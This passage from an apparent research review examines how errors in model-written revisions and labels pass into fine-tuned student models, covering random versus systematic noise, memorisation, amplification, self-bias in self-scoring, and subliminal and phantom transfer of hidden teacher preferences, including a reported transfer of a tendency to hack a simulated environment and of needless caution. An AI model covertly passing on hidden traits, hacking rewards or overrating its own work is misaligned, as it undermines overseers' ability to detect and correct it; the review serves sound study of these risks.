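With batches of 500 and a correlation of only 0.1 between errors in the same batch, the noise in the average rises from 0.02 to 0.14 hedges. The average is then about as precise as one from 196 independent revisions, even though there are 10,000. If all the errors in a batch are identical, there are only 20 independent errors to average, and the noise is 0.45 hedges. The direction of that error is random, but a student trained on this one dataset learns it as it would learn a shared shift.

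A large number of examples doesn't guarantee that errors cancel, as an experiment by Abreu and colleagues shows. They kept the dataset at 10 million paragraphs and varied the number of experts. Each expert repeated the same false beliefs in every paragraph, so more text from one expert added no independent errors. The student became much more accurate than the experts only when there were enough experts. A reviser that gets a fact wrong every time is like a single expert, so sampling it more often repeats the mistake.

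Random errors also average out over fewer examples than the whole dataset, because different kinds of prompt warrant different answers. If 400 of the 10,000 prompts are about medicine and the student learns a separate level of hedging for them, the noise in that level is 2/√400, or 0.1 hedges. For a topic with four prompts, the noise is one full hedge, as large as the shared shift in the earlier example. Random errors therefore cancel best for habits that apply to all answers and worst for rare facts.

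Random label errors still do harm in experiments with limited data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three language models on classifying reviews as positive or negative, after flipping a share of the training labels. All the flip rates were below one half, and the models used greedy decoding, so the flips should have done no harm with unlimited data. Qwen2, with half a billion parameters, fell from 94.4% accuracy on clean labels to 90.7% with 20% flipped, 81.6% with 30% and 57.7% with 40%, which is not far above guessing. Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, still scored 85.1% with 40% flipped. Qwen2's steep fall between 30% and 40% would be expected if the data needed rises from about 6 times to 25 times the amount needed with clean labels, but the experiment didn't vary the amount of data, so it can't confirm that explanation.

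In translation, the same two models lost only about two points on a standard quality score when 40% of the training translations were unrelated sentences. That fits the prediction for scattered errors. In question answering, random wrong answers did more damage, and Llama-2 scored lower when 30% of the training answers were wrong than when 40% were, so the type of error doesn't fully explain the damage.

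### Memorisation over repeated passes

The averaging argument holds if the student must give one answer to many similar prompts. But if every prompt in the dataset is different, a large student can reach the lowest possible loss by assigning probability 1 to each stored revision, errors included. During the first pass, the student trains on each example at most once, so it mostly learns what the examples have in common. On later passes, it trains on the same errors again and can associate them with particular prompts.

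The 2022 constitutional pipeline trained on the revisions from all four rounds. A student model cannot give probability 1 to four different answers to the same prompt, so it fits them best by giving each a probability of one quarter.

A model fine-tuned on one answer per prompt can memorise its training data completely. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions and measured how often the model's most probable next token matched the training text. For the two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, it matched about 76% of the time after one pass through the data, 98% after sixteen and 100% after thirty-two.

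Memorised errors do not necessarily affect other prompts. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a random wrong sum. By step 4,000, the model gave the right first digit for nearly all the mislabelled additions, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to reproduce the wrong answers. By the end it had memorised almost all of them, but its accuracy on new additions was still nearly perfect. Even for the memorised additions, Du and colleagues found traces of the correct answer in the model's middle layers, with the wrong answer replacing it only near the output.

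This result suggests stopping early, before the student memorises the errors. However, in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, and gave some of the sums random wrong answers. The networks fitted the wrong answers before the right ones. Liu and Lu used the whole dataset for every update, and they attribute this order to the stronger push that each wrong answer exerts under these conditions.

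Liu and Lu also found that memorised errors can spoil answers to new questions. With 80% of the training answers wrong, the networks did badly on new sums, even though that error rate is well below the 99% limit that the formula from Priebe and colleagues gives for 113 possible answers. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, the same networks got nearly all the new sums right. The networks had learned the rule, but the memorised errors masked it. Du and colleagues saw no such damage at an error rate of 5%, but they expect that a high enough rate would stop a model from generalising.

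Both experiments used small networks trained from scratch on arithmetic. For pretrained language models, the effect of repeated passes depends on what the researchers measure. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the loss on unseen examples fell until about the second pass and then rose again. On a customer-support task, more passes also lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of general instruction following, from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight.

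Kopiczko and colleagues also saw the loss on unseen text rise, yet accuracy on hard mathematics and science questions improved until the models had memorised nearly everything. One of their models did 12 to 26 percentage points better after 128 passes over 400 solutions than after one pass over 51,200. Solutions that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as correct ones. After sixteen passes, models trained on wrong solutions scored 29% on the science questions, compared with 23% for those trained on correct solutions. The researchers suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may have made them more instructive. Part of the gain from repetition came from learning to finish, since models completed 24% of their answers after one pass and 89% after thirty-two. These tests score the final answer, so they would not show whether a model had also memorised stray hedges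 or misplaced caveats.

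## Experiments that hold the error rate fixed and change the kind of error

If the theory is right, two datasets with the same error rate can produce very different student models. Researchers have tested this by keeping the share of wrong examples fixed and changing how the errors are distributed. Most of these experiments use labels, such as the digit shown in an image, because labels are clearly right or wrong and easy to corrupt in a controlled way.

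### Wrong labels that concentrate on one answer

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on correctly labelled pictures mixed with many more copies that had random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, their best network still recognised 91% of handwritten digits. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11% of all the labels were correct, while each wrong digit accounted for just under 10%. That margin of about one percentage point was enough for the network to learn the right labels.

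They then fixed the ratio at 20 noisy labels for each correct one and made the noise favour particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed close to that under evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. Favouring a wrong digit that networks tend to confuse with the right one made little difference. This is expected from the majority-vote argument, because a classifier gives its most probable answer.

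The experiment also supports the idea that random errors cancel during training. Larger batches made networks trained on noisy data more accurate, and when Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased. With ordinary batches, noisier data required more correct examples. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct examples when there were 10 noisy labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

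Rolnick and colleagues kept every correct example and added noisy ones. More often, errors replace correct examples, and concentrated errors then do more harm than random ones. Khan and Misri trained a text classifier that lost about twice as much accuracy to concentrated errors as to random ones at the same 20% error rate. By their estimate, 2,818 examples were equivalent to about 1,098 clean ones when the errors were random, and to about 455 when they were concentrated. Each figure comes from a single training run. The concentrated errors all went to one wrong option, which was also an easily confused one. Khan and Misri didn't test a fixed wrong option chosen at random, so their results don't separate the effects of these two properties.

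Khan and Misri's study gives a hint about which kind of error a language model makes. A second model relabelled the test items and disagreed with the first on 33 multiple-choice questions. In 16 of them, it chose the easily confused option that Khan and Misri had used for their concentrated errors, while about nine would be expected by chance. But a stricter count gives only 11.

### Errors the student can copy

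In the digit experiment, the noise depended on the digit but not on the image. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and in an appendix they varied how well the strong model could predict each error from the input.

Burns and colleagues began with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers a language model uses internally to represent a text. The texts came from SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor probe could use only some of those numbers and the student probe could use all of them, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The researchers trained supervisors on 10,000 examples, had them label 13,000 more, and trained students on those labels. The students were barely more accurate than their supervisors. They also agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors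 were right, which means the students had learned many of the errors.

The researchers then flipped some of the true labels at random until their error rate matched each supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

In a third version, Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels from a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. Training had removed the random errors and kept the ones the student could copy, as the theory predicts for a reviser with both kinds of fault. The setting is very simple, though, with a single dataset and a student built so that copying was possible.

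A broader test used several datasets and six sets of labels for each, all with the same error rate. One set came from a weak model. For the others, the researchers started from the true labels and flipped those of

- examples chosen at random,
- the longest examples,
- the shortest examples,
- the examples on which a strong model was least confident, or
- the examples that a strong model got right with the most confidence.

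Results varied widely between the six. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. With labels from a weak model, they often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. Students learned the errors much faster when the longest examples had the wrong labels. Length is easy to detect, and the longest examples had no correct labels to offset the errors. The random set had the same overall error rate, but wrong labels were a minority among examples of any length.

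In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues ended each prompt with the weak supervisor's label, in wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match its training labels by repeating what it had just read. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels the student recovered. If the supervisor scores 70%, the strong model 90% and the student 74%, the student has recovered 0.2 of the gap. The average was about 0.2 on the original tasks but 0.002 with the label in the prompt, so the students in this test did essentially no better than their supervisor.

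They also tried a modified loss that favours confident predictions, even ones that contradict the label. This raised the recovered share to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but to only 0.046 when the label was in the prompt. A remedy that works on hard-to-copy errors may therefore do little against easy-to-copy ones. In self-revision, the student's prompt doesn't contain the reviser's answer, but the student often shares a base model with the reviser, which probably puts it between these two cases.

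### A model's own errors against random flips

Most of these errors were artificial. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) compares random flips with a real model's errors. The model, BiomedCLIP, matches medical images to written descriptions. When it labelled images of lymph-node tissue for the presence of cancer, it was wrong 27.2% of the time. The researchers trained one set of classifiers on 50,000 of its labels and another on true labels with 27.2% flipped at random. They added between 10 and 1,000 expert labels to each set's training data.

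Each classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random image with cancer above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored between 0.841 and 0.854, and those trained on randomly flipped labels scored between 0.938 and 0.958. BiomedCLIP itself scored about 0.84, so the classifiers trained on its labels did only about as well as it did. The choice of classifier made little difference, since six designs trained on BiomedCLIP's labels, with between 8 million and 89 million parameters, all scored between 0.841 and 0.865.

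Performance fell as more data with the same systematic errors was added. A classifier trained on 5,000 expert labels alone scored 0.970. Adding 1,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels lowered the score to 0.954, and adding 50,000 lowered it to 0.874.

On images of skin lesions, BiomedCLIP's labels were again worse than random flips at the same rate, but on chest X-rays they were better, with scores of about 0.62 compared with 0.58 to 0.60. BiomedCLIP judged only whether each X-ray looked abnormal, and the researchers used that judgement as the label for each of fifteen categories, most of them rare conditions. If a condition appears in 100 of 5,000 X-rays, flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 72 of the 100 correctly marked, alongside about 1,390 false alarms. A classifier could still find the pattern with unlimited data, but 5,000 images are too few. BiomedCLIP's errors were systematic,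 but its labels were still informative because an abnormal-looking X-ray is more likely to show any given condition.

Systematic errors are not always worse than random ones at the same rate. Which is worse also depends on how much information the labels still carry about the right answer, and on whether there is enough data for the random errors to cancel. Like a rare condition, a caveat that belongs in only one answer in fifty could be obscured by random errors in a small set of revisions.

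### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

The experiments described so far used classifiers that choose from a short list. Krestnikov instead trained language models from scratch to write out solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as 2x + 11 where the answer was 2x + 15. In another, they all followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Half the solutions were wrong in both versions.

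A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the right solution half the probability. Measuring a preference for the right answer is harder than it looks, however. Suppose that a model gives 50% to the right answer and spreads the other 50% evenly over twelve possible wrong ones, because it can't tell which will appear. Each wrong answer then has about 4%. In a comparison with any one of them, the right answer wins by twelve to one, although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

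$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right}) + \sum_j P(\text{wrong}_j)}$$

A model that matches the frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many wrong answers there are.

With random errors, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) gave the right answer a share of 59.0%, and 59.4% on a second set of problems. The usual comparison with a single wrong answer would have given 77.6%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, no model of any size preferred the right answer, and the shares ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. The false solutions were slightly shorter, and short texts tend to get more probability, so the shares moved closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

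The preference against random errors is small, and most of the practical benefit came from greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and those trained on the false rule solved 35.5%. There was also a 15-point gap at 12 million parameters, where the summed measure showed no preference for the right answer. As in the example of Australia's capital, the right answer can be the most probable one simply because the errors are spread over many different wrong answers.

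Frequency had a strong effect when the errors were consistent. The smallest model favoured the false rule in 72% of comparisons when that rule made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it made up 80%. The right answer did better when the errors were random. With four random wrong solutions and one right one per problem, the right answer had a 36% share in the 86-million-parameter model, compared with the 20% expected if the model had matched the frequencies.

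### When the model can predict which error will appear

Another experiment comes close to isolating predictability. Krestnikov drew every wrong answer from the same set of about 17 possible errors per problem and varied how the error was chosen. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts to add to the correct product, a rule that a model can learn. In another, the choice depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, which the models never learned to use. Krestnikov ran the main versions on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems.

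| How the training data chose the wrong answer | Share for the right answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By the sum of all the numbers (not learned) | 53.2–56.1% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By two or three digits (partly learned) | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit (learned best) | 43.1–44.7% |

Like the checksum, the rule that the models couldn't learn had about the same effect as random errors. The models gave the right answer less often as the rule became easier to learn.

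In the 474-million-parameter models, the right answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the rule selected, so the low shares in the last row don't mean that the models had come to prefer the false answer. Much of the remaining probability went to other wrong answers. The saved results can't show whether the models moved towards the false rule or became less sure of the right answer. The versions with random and learnable errors also used different problems, although the same program generated both sets.

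Krestnikov withdrew three claims from an earlier version of the paper. The first was that models resist an error more strongly when it takes more information to describe. In one experiment behind that claim, models trained on one false rule preferred the right answer in 47% of comparisons, and models trained on two did so in 79%. On the summed measure, the share stayed at about 48%, because the second rule had only split the probability of the wrong answers. The second claim was that models actively prefer consistent errors, but the apparent preference arose because the false solutions were shorter. The third was that models of every size prefer right answers, but on the main set of problems this preference appeared only at 86 million parameters.

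Krestnikov can't fully explain one exception, a false rule that added the same fixed amount to the first multiplication in each problem and left the later steps correct. This rule was as consistent as the others, yet the right answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. So consistency alone doesn't determine whether a model resists an error.

All these models were trained from scratch, almost entirely on mathematics problems, so they had to learn the right rule and the errors at the same time. A pretrained student model has already learned many right answers, which may help it resist false ones. This is less likely to help with hedging or tone, where prior training doesn't single out one right answer. Krestnikov also replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on a mixture of original and altered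 paragraphs again showed no preference for the originals. Random replacements could take too many forms to measure fairly, so the contrast between random and systematic errors remains untested on ordinary text.

### Corrupted answers in fine-tuning

In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) fine-tuned 23 pretrained models, with between 270 million and 4 billion parameters, on about 11,000 instructions and answers. They corrupted 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the answers in one of four ways: replacing them with answers taken at random from other questions, replacing them with answers that a language model had written to contradict the request, reversing the order of the words, or reversing the order of the letters.

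The models learned some of these patterns at a much lower rate of corruption than others. When 25% of the training answers were reversed, the models reversed nearly all of their own. Many models also learned to contradict the request at 25%, although on average this levelled off at about 70% of their answers. Mismatched answers required the highest rate. The models kept answering the question as long as some of the training answers did, and gave irrelevant answers almost every time only when all the training answers were irrelevant.

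The contradictory answers resemble a reviser's false corrections, and the models learned the habit behind them even though the content was different each time. Reversed text is a less useful comparison because it changes every word of an answer and is extremely easy to detect, so how quickly models learned it may be a poor guide to how they learn subtler faults.

Larger models were better at learning to contradict the request. By contrast, Burns and colleagues had found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, and the difference was greatest on the questions the supervisor got wrong. Their larger students still learned some errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the recovered share of the performance gap by 15 percentage points, although finding that point requires the true answers.

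The two results may be compatible. A weak model's mistakes come from its lack of ability, and a stronger model may have no simple way to reproduce them. Writing the opposite of what a user asked for, by contrast, requires understanding the request. If this explanation is right, larger students would be better at copying errors that follow an idea they can represent. Needless caution and agreement with the user both seem to be errors of this kind, but neither study tested them.

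In reasoning, how far an error spreads within an answer may also matter. *Shape of Thought* (2025) summarises 2024 work by Havrilla and Iyer, which found that language models tolerate many isolated slips in worked solutions, such as single miscalculations, but are sensitive to even a few errors that corrupt all the later steps.

### Noise without a matched comparison

*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* provides less direct evidence. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 on web text mixed with sequences of random tokens. When 20% of the data was gibberish, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. The gibberish was distinct from the real text and never gave a wrong continuation of a sensible sentence, so the model could learn both without conflict. This result is sometimes a reason for optimism about noisy data, but it may not apply to flawed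 revisions, which give wrong answers to sensible prompts.

Ru and colleagues also tried noise drawn from a narrower range of tokens, which made it easier to predict. This noise raised the loss on clean text less than fully random tokens did. An easily learned error does harm when it changes the model's answers to ordinary prompts, which this noise did not do.

Lu and Smith, who trained small classifiers on a language model's labels, found more damage. When a 3-billion-parameter model labelled product descriptions, the classifier trained on its labels was right 66% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on human labels. On other datasets, the classifiers did especially badly on rare categories, as the labelling model had. Accuracy also levelled off earlier as they added data. Lu and Smith attribute this to systematic errors, and the plateau is consistent with that explanation. But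 they had no comparison set with the same number of random errors, so they couldn't measure how much of the damage came from the kind of error.

One of their remedies complicates the explanation. They labelled each text several times, with different examples in the prompt, and used a human label wherever the answers disagreed. For political manifestos, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.6%, close to the 83.6% achieved with human labels. Labels that change with the prompt suggest unstable judgement more than a fixed bias. The unstable labels may have caused much of the harm, or they may have occurred on difficult texts where the model was also biased.

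### No matched experiment on self-revision

None of these experiments trained a student on a model's revisions of its own drafts. Most used labels, and the rest used deliberately corrupted text or mathematics. A search found no study that trains on self-revisions and varies the kind of error at a fixed error rate.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) studies training on a model's own revisions. The researchers recorded how one round of revision changed 100 answers to reasoning problems by Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model corrected 27 of its 41 wrong answers but made 12 of its 59 right answers wrong, so accuracy rose from 59% to 74%. The paper gives the balance between corrections and new mistakes as part of the reason that the method helps larger models more than a 1-billion-parameter one. It doesn't show whether the 12 new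 mistakes had anything in common.

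## When consistent errors are learned, and when they are amplified

If the mistakes in a set of revisions share a pattern, the student may reproduce the pattern at the rate found in the data, or it may amplify the pattern, producing it more often than it appears in the data. Developers can therefore rely on keeping a fault rare in the data only if training doesn't amplify it.

### A ratio of two rates

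Let *d* be the share of revisions that contain a fault, and *s* the share of the trained student's answers that contain it, on new prompts of the same kinds. The amplification ratio is

$$A = \frac{s}{d}$$

If 30% of the revisions end with a needless disclaimer and 30% of the student's answers do too, *A* is 1, and the student has learned the fault at the same rate as it appears in its data. If 60% of the student's answers end with one, *A* is 2. For a fault measured by amount, such as the number of unnecessary hedges, *d* and *s* can be averages.

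The ratio of the student's final rate to the rate in the data can be misleading without the student's rate before training. Suppose a student already added the disclaimer to 50% of its answers, trained on revisions with a rate of 30%, and ended at 40%. The ratio is 1.33, but the fault became less common during training, falling from 50% to 40%. Training has amplified a fault only if the student's final rate is higher than both the rate in the data and the student's rate before training.

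The ratio of a fault's frequency in a model's answers to its frequency in the training data can vary widely between faults. In the experiments by Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani, reversed text made up a quarter of the training answers and nearly all of the models' own, a ratio of almost 4. The ratio was below 1 for answers that belonged to other questions.

A similar ratio can be calculated for the reviser. Suppose a fault appears in 10% of drafts, 30% of revisions and 45% of the student's answers. Revision has tripled the rate, and training has multiplied it by a further 1.5. Only the increase from training counts as amplification here, but users would notice the combined effect.

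### Decoding can raise the ratio without further training

Suppose a fault depends on one choice between two tokens, and the student matches its data exactly. At temperature *T*, its rate follows from

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{d}{1-d}\right)^{1/T}$$

| Share of revisions with the fault | Student at temperature 1 | Student at temperature 0.5 | Student with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
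| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

Lower temperatures amplify a majority habit and suppress a minority one, and greedy decoding does this most strongly. This effect can't explain the reversed answers, because a student that had only matched a 25% rate would have reversed none of its answers under greedy decoding.

Decoding can also strengthen a habit when the reviser writes the data. He and colleagues sampled their training answers at temperature 0.7. At that setting, a habit with a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1 appears in 64% of the revisions, and a student that matches them learns the higher rate. A developer can separate the two effects by measuring the student at temperature 1 and then at the setting users will get.

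### Habits that spread to other prompts

A student model can repeat a habit at its original rate on the prompts where the data contained it, and still show it more often overall because the habit spreads to other prompts. Suppose 10% of prompts are medical, 60% of the medical revisions contain needless advice to see a professional, and no other revisions do. The needless advice is then in 6% of the dataset. If the student gives it in 60% of all its answers, the ratio of the student's rate to the data's rate is 1 on medical prompts and 10 overall.

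Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in revision itself. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, then told it there might be an error and asked for a corrected solution. They built two datasets from its answers. One contained only revisions that turned a wrong draft into a right answer, and the other paired wrong answers with right ones to the same problem. They also made a second version of each dataset that added pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave a draft alone.

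| Training data | Right at first attempt | Right at second attempt | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right–right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right–right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

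All figures are shares of the whole set of problems. None of the successful revisions spoiled a right answer, yet the student trained on them spoiled more right answers than the original model had. Every example had replaced the draft's answer, and the student also replaced answers that needed no change. The student in the last row kept all its answers instead. Its training data also followed every wrong draft with a right answer, but it corrected none of its own wrong drafts, apparently because it had learned from the right–right pairs to keep its answer. Greedy decoding could also produce an all-or-nothing result like this.

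Kumar and colleagues also measured how much text changed between attempts. The original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, whereas the fine-tuned models often made no edits. A second problem was that, during training, the student became better at correcting a fixed set of drafts from the original model but worse at correcting the drafts it now wrote itself.

He et al. had more success with training on revisions. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, revision raised their original 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.6% to 60.7%. After the first phase of training, revision raised it from 66.7% to 71.7%. This result is compatible with that of Kumar et al. because the tasks differ. He et al.'s model revises after a fixed sentence that reveals whether the draft was right. Kumar et al.'s model had to infer this, and a model that can't tell right drafts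 from wrong ones has to apply the same policy to both.

The student model trained by He and colleagues also learned the draft-then-revision format of its training examples. Its answers to the competition problems grew from about 3,700 tokens to about 8,500, close to the 8,800 that the original model used for a draft and a revision together. In one printed example, it breaks off and writes almost the same words about starting over that appeared in its training data. This looks like learning with a ratio near 1. The second phase of training removed the extra length.

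An arithmetic-puzzle experiment by He and colleagues shows that fine-tuning on revisions can improve a model even when some of them are wrong. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 41% of the puzzles at the first attempt. Training on unfiltered revisions raised this to 53%, training on its own correct first attempts to 55%, and training on correct revisions to 63%. He and colleagues write that noisy revisions "actively hurt", which is true compared with filtered data but not compared with the model before fine-tuning.

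Sometimes a fault in the student only loosely resembles the one in the data. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the 2022 constitutional method with Llama 3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and 10,000 revisions. The share of attacks that drew a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%, but some of the final model's answers ended by repeating the same polite closing lines, each with a smiley. Zhang found repeated emojis in many of the revisions and concluded that the student had imitated the repetition, but with whole sentences instead of emojis.

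Zhang didn't test this explanation by removing the emojis, retraining and checking whether the repetition stopped, but left such cleaning to future work. The fault also appeared in a model that had a second stage of training on preferences between pairs of answers, so the revisions may not have been the only cause. A model that had not learned when to stop could produce the same loop. Zhang attributes the fault to the model's small size because the original 52-billion-parameter model did not have it, but the two projects also used different data and training methods. Without counts of the repetition in both the revisions and the student's answers, we can conclude at most that a fault can change form, and can learn little about amplification.

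### A reviser that scores its own revisions

A model that revises text over several rounds can make a fault more common before fine-tuning begins. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Pride and Prejudice*, using models that are now old. Each model translated a text, then gave feedback on its translation, scored it and revised it for up to ten rounds. They defined self-bias as the average amount by which a model's score for its own text exceeds the text's true quality, with both measured on a scale from −25 to 0. For three of the models, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations before the first round and after the tenth.

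| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. One original described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic, which GPT-4 translated as four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. The human score and GPT-4's own score were both −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 had replaced "without diabetes" with "non-diabetic" and changed a few other words. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave the translation 0, a perfect score.

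Part of the growth in bias comes from the procedure. The pipeline accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the model's score could rise but not fall. Even random scoring errors would then produce a growing bias. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good revisions would score about 4.6 points too high on average. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may also favour text in their own style. The models overrated their translations by 8 to 20 points before any selection, but it is unclear how much of the later growth comes from a preference for their own style and how much from selecting revisions with random errors in their favour.

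When a model selects which revisions to keep, its random errors of judgement can become a systematic error in the training data, because whatever it tends to overrate becomes more common among the versions it keeps. The 2022 constitutional pipeline avoided this selection because it kept the revisions from every round. Xu and colleagues found that larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias. They did no fine-tuning, so their results concern only how faults enter the data.

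### When reviser and student are the same model

A student that starts from the same model as the reviser may already have the reviser's habits. It might seem that training would then strengthen them, but a shared habit doesn't become stronger just because the student trains on it. Suppose the student trains on answers that it sampled from itself at temperature 1, without any revision or selection. Let ∇ stand for the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The average push from these answers is

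$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so raising some lowers others. If the student hedges in 40% of its answers and so do the training examples, these changes cancel on average and training doesn't systematically change the rate. A finite sample will move it slightly by chance, in either direction. For the habit to grow, something has to make the revisions differ from what the student would have written, such as an instruction to be more cautious, a selection rule or a low temperature.

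A student model can be very good at absorbing differences between itself and a teacher built from the same base model. The clearest evidence comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a standing instruction to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train the student on the rest, without the instruction. The student then often names the owl as its favourite animal.

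Owls never appear in the data, so *d* is zero and the amplification ratio is undefined. Researchers instead compare the student with a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The set-up resembles self-revision, in which the reviser is also a base model with an added instruction, such as a principle from a constitution. Revisions might therefore pass on more of an instruction's influence than a reader could detect in them, though these experiments didn't test revisions.

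In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much it matters that the teacher and student share a base model. They used versions of Pythia, a family of small open models, that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted a training run as a clear success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control did.

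| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared base therefore makes a very large difference, but it is not essential. Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal in the numbers by replacing them with random draws that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. Between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in the Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo, another open family. At least some of the hidden signal was a shared shift in how often each number appeared, which no reader would think to check.

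Researchers disagree about how easily the effect occurs in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less compute by freezing the model and training a small add-on, and not when they trained all of a model's weights. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap using 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A fully trained student named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest add-on. But they found that full training can also transfer the preference with far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full training in a small model.

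More distinct examples strengthened the effect, but repeating a small dataset did not, which fits the averaging argument. Feng and colleagues offer a related explanation. They suggest that limits on training and larger datasets both favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is the simple solution here. Their figures are for the training settings that gave the strongest transfer, so they show what can happen more than what typically happens.

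The hidden preferences often depend on the context in which they were learned. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) as in training, but in 12.9% when they removed it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that improved letter counting and a tendency to hack in a simulated environment did transfer, although the effect depended on the exact setup. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also acquired traits related to the teacher's.

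A variant called phantom transfer is closer to self-revision, because the teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing numbers. Filters remove any answer that refers to the teacher's favourite subject, such as the United Kingdom. Feng and colleagues note that people and models can often still find traces of the preference in the remaining answers. These traces may be why the preference can also pass to a different model family. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes that transfer between families can happen even through a simple dataset of concise answers.

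### Model-written data that did not deepen a bias

Training on a model's own output doesn't always strengthen its faults. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected it to but found no consistent effect. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This shortcut fails for pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", which are common in a separate test set.

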